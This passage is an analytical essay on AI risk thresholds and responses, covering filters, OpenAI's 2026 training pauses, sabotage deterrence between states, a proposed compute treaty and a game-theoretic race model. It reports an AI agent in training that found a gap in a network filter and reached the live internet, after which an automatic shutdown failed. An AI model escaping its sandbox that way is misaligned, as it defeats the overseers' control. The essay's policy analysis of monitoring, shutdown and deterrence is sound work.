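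Bush put a similar burden of proof on Saddam Hussein and responded with an invasion, whereas a company that can't show its model is safe responds by adding a filter. Suppose the filter costs $20 million a year, including the time it wastes for biologists with legitimate questions, and halves the chance of an attack that would do $10 billion in damage. It breaks even when the chance of the attack is 0.4 percent a year. A company that suspects a one percent chance should install the filter, just as it would if the attack were certain. If the real chance is only 0.1 percent, the filter costs $15 million a year more than it saves until the company finds out and removes it. Treating the model as dangerous is a sound rule here because the filter does little harm and is easy to remove.

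Once a threshold triggers action, companies may rarely undo it, because risks get harder to rule out as models improve. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "High" risk, with an emphasis on cybersecurity. A label that goes on every new model doesn't help staff decide which ones need the most attention. Filters also block people who study diseases or defend computer networks, and some of them will switch to a model without filters.

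On cybersecurity, though, the caution was justified. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's next threshold, "Critical". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed after further tests that it did. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

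### Stopping work

A pause in training costs a company more than a filter does. OpenAI announced one in August 2026, after the early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI then adopted. Monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run. They therefore treat the threat as real only until someone has checked it, and a mistaken pause delays training.

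According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, much of the work paused in August had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, and the company gave priority to moving its safety research. A pause on everything also delays the research that is supposed to make AI safe. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing needed during development at 20 percent and predicted slower releases.

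A second pause followed on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and testing of its most capable models. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring software detected the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The August procedure allowed about one hour in total. Meeting such a limit requires testing the shutdown as well as defining the trigger.

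OpenAI could justify this pause without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because its case that the training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and the model had reached it. The company also announced that it would end the pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and its own testers had made further attempts to break the system. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026)). OpenAI barred the new runs from the internet, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. By November it had a system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

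The eleven-day pause shows that a leading company will stop on its own to fix a specific fault, but not that it would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

Anthropic's policy once committed it to hold back a model if it couldn't provide the safeguards that the model's abilities required. But Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them, as Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. When OpenAI paused in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its commitment to safety hadn't changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

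### Are fixed triggers worth having?

A company that waits until something goes wrong to decide whether to pause will have a lot of money at stake in the decision. A threshold set earlier, before anyone knows which project it will stop, is harder to tailor to the company's interests. A clear threshold also helps companies cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a climate disaster. When they didn't know where the danger began, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. A slightly misplaced threshold may therefore be better than none.

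But a threshold can also be badly placed. When OpenAI paused in August, it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Mengesha adds that triggers that go off too easily lose credibility, and people then push to relax them.

Rivals who don't stop are a more serious problem. Suppose a careful company is ahead of a careless one, and that building a very powerful AI first carries a five percent chance of catastrophe for the careful company and ten percent for the careless one. If the careful company pauses, it can cut its own risk to one percent, but it may lose the lead. If it still finishes first half the time, the overall risk is 5.5 percent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10), slightly worse than if it had carried on. If it finishes first 60 percent of the time, the risk falls to 4.6 percent. A company should therefore pause if its lead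 is long, but may do harm by pausing if its lead is short. The weakness of this argument is that each company supplies its own numbers and can easily believe it is the careful one.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI suggested in a post that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds, because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI didn't specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass. It also has a commercial interest in the idea, because its own recent pauses put it at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't pause.

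### Sabotage between governments

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang doubt that governments would keep to a voluntary pause. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think governments will instead restrain each other by threatening sabotage. A country that rushes to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect those rivals to disable the project first. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

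They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

1. Spying on developers.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Developers can repeat a corrupted training run, but they would need years to rebuild a large data centre, and any deaths in an attack on one would be irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and hope the threat alone will keep countries from rushing AI development.

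"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state can expect to lose its AI project to sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The most frightened rival therefore decides whether an attack happens. Suppose that five governments could sabotage a harmless project, and that each has a ten percent chance in a given year of wrongly judging it dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them attacks that year is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵).

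It is also unclear how much risk is unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They want countries to keep their own AI projects near that limit, but they don't offer it as a trigger for sabotage. A government that applied it to its rivals' projects would be using a threshold more than 3,000 times lower than Cheney's one percent, and would have a reason to attack nearly all of those projects.

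Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so Hendrycks and colleagues think these failures offer good cover for sabotage. But a government whose training run fails because of an ordinary bug may then suspect sabotage and retaliate against someone who did nothing.

### A ban backed by force

In a 2023 Time magazine article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to enforce it even against countries that hadn't signed, bombing a data centre if necessary and accepting some risk of nuclear war. He thought that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely kill everyone, so he wasn't treating a small chance as a certainty.

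Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute have since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented in 2026 at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want both countries to lead a coalition. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those that use more than 10²². Inspectors would have to monitor any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

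The treaty's limit on computing is a measurable quantity that all sides would have agreed on beforehand, so a country couldn't attack merely because it was afraid. But the limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues choose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need. They admit the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. A coalition could lift the limits when the research allowed, though they expect this might take decades.

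Some argue that even a ten percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that other industries take strict precautions against far smaller risks. A ten percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800 million lives, which can justify a very expensive treaty. It doesn't follow that it can justify bombing, because the case for an attack depends on how much of that risk the attack would remove. Suppose that destroying one data centre in a nuclear-armed country would cut the risk of extinction by only one percentage point, because others would continue the work elsewhere. That would save an expected 80 million lives. If the attack also had a five percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed two billion people, it would cause an expected 100 million deaths.

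Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would put the first figure much higher and get the opposite answer. The government that owns the data centre would probably put it much lower and regard the attack as unprovoked. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and think a determined coalition could "sufficiently suppress" development elsewhere. If sanctions failed, the coalition would still face Yudkowsky's question about force.

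### Why a greater danger may not slow the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that countries may not slow down by themselves as the danger grows. He models two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people do. By "preemption" he means deploying an AGI before the rival does, not attacking the rival.

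In the model, *V* is the value of a safe AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the loss that each state suffers if it isn't safe. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan takes to be close to zero. More safety research raises *π*, but it takes time. The expected payoffs are:

*Deploying first: π(1 − S)V − (1 − π)D − I*

*Deploying second: πSV − (1 − π)D*

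The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because an unsafe AGI harms both states no matter who built it. It therefore cancels out when a state compares the two, and going first is better whenever:

*V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)*

The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear in this condition. But a state that counted the expected loss, and had no rival, would deploy only if *V* were above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between the two levels the "suicide region", where each state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. The table shows an example in which deployment costs 10, the AGI has an even chance of being safe and the winner takes everything.

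| Loss to each state from a catastrophe | A racing state deploys if AGI is worth more than | Deploying pays for a state without rivals above | Deploying pays for both states together above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 200 | 20 | 220 | 420 |
| 400 | 20 | 420 | 820 |

As the possible catastrophe gets worse, the first column of values stays at 20 and the suicide region grows. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more reluctant to attack.

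The race gets worse when each state believes it is the more careful one. Suppose the loss from an unsafe AGI is 200, and each state thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. Each then believes that going first would prevent an expected loss of 20, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing.

The main result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy. A state that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe only because the other deploys, and the model has no outcome in which both wait. Pollack's argument that the choice in Iraq was between war now and war later similarly left out the possibility of no war. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose whether to race, and mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage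 of going first. Tan replies that the race has already begun. His model therefore shows how dangerous it is to believe that a rival can't be stopped, but it can't show whether that belief is true.

How valuable a safe AGI must be before states race to build it depends on the probability of a catastrophe but not on its size, which cancels out. If the chance that the AGI is safe falls from 50 percent to one percent, the required value rises from 20 to 1,000, because states gain nothing from winning an unsafe AGI. Convincing governments that a catastrophe is likely should therefore slow them down more than convincing them that it would be enormous.

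People also disagree about whether the winner would take everything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds that some experts expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest. Others expect humanity to lose control of it, in which case nobody wins. A third group expects AI to replace many workers without letting one country overpower the others. Only the first view fits Tan's assumption well.

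Tan suggests changing what the states stand to gain and lose. One option is to require developers to post a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the loss from the catastrophe to remove the suicide region completely. Nobody could afford that, but a smaller deposit would help. Countries could also agree to share the gains. In the example with a loss of 200, guaranteeing the loser about 48 percent of the value would make a racing state wait until deployment was worthwhile for both.

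### Two states that each fear a one percent strike

The race becomes more dangerous if states may also attack each other's projects. Suppose that each of two states thinks there is a one percent chance that the other will strike. Striking costs a state 30 in retaliation and lost trade. A state that is struck while waiting suffers damage of 100, but one that has also struck suffers only 30, because its own attack weakens the enemy's. Its total losses are then:

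| | The other state waits | The other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 0 | 100 |
| **It strikes** | 30 | 60 |

At a probability of one percent, waiting has an expected loss of 1 and striking has an expected loss of 30.3 (0.99 × 30 + 0.01 × 60). Waiting is better until the chance of an attack reaches about 43 percent. But a state that follows Cheney's rule literally treats the attack as certain, so it compares a loss of 100 from waiting with a loss of 60 from striking, and strikes. If both states follow the rule, each loses 60, when each would have lost nothing if both had waited, and each will conclude that it was right about the other.

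One such state is enough to start the war. If the first state knows that the second follows the rule, it should expect an attack with a probability far above 43 percent. By ordinary expected-value reasoning, it should then strike too.

Agreed limits and inspections are the usual answer. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give countries the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually carry these out, reporting only whether a site complies so that its secrets stay protected. If inspections lowered each side's estimate of the danger from 20 percent to 5 percent, two states that weigh probabilities would be comfortably below the point at which they would act. Two states that follow the one percent rule would still act, because 5 percent is above their threshold. Tan also warns that inspections calm a race only while neither side is close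 to finishing. A state that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to explain in advance how their attacks would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They recommend building data centres far from cities and creating off-switches that countries could use jointly to stop projects. Limiting the damage can remove the motive to strike first. If remote sites and backups cut the damage from any strike by 60 percent, a state that waited and was struck would lose 40, while one that also struck would lose 42 (30 + 12), so even a state that took Cheney's rule literally would wait.

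They want countries to agree not to bury or fortify data centres, because nobody could deter a country whose project was safe from attack. This leaves the projects exposed, but neither side can escape retaliation by striking first, because the missiles and hackers that would retaliate are elsewhere. This deterrent lasts only until one side's AI is good enough to disable the other's forces.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

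OpenAI sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, and decided itself when to pause and resume. The company knows its models best, but it loses money whenever it stops, which biases it against stopping. In a contest of sabotage, the attacker makes all these decisions and is biased toward acting, since it suffers little from wrongly wrecking someone else's project unless the owner retaliates.

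Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and a company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its trigger was met. The bond would penalize ignoring a real warning, but acting on a false one would need a penalty too, or the register would recreate the incentives that led intelligence analysts to exaggerate. An outside check before the decision, like the one Stern and Wiener proposed for preventive war, matters even more when the action is an attack on another country.

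Whoever starts a response should also say what would end it. OpenAI did this for its September pause, and its framework requires staff to record what might invalidate a judgment that a model is safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such documentation lets outsiders see which assumption failed. A missile strike can't be reversed, so its assumptions have to be checked beforehand.

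Under the break-even formula, harsher responses require a higher probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage and each of three responses would halve its chance. A safeguard that costs $100 million breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 0.02 percent, and a pause that costs $5 billion breaks even at one percent. A military attack that does $500 billion in harm breaks even only if the catastrophe is certain.

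If the possible loss is human extinction, the formula no longer rules out any action, as in Häggström's story about bombing Germany. A government considering force should therefore also need evidence that doesn't depend on its own fear, such as an inspector's finding that a country has trained a model above an agreed limit. A rival's belief that the project is too risky doesn't meet that requirement.
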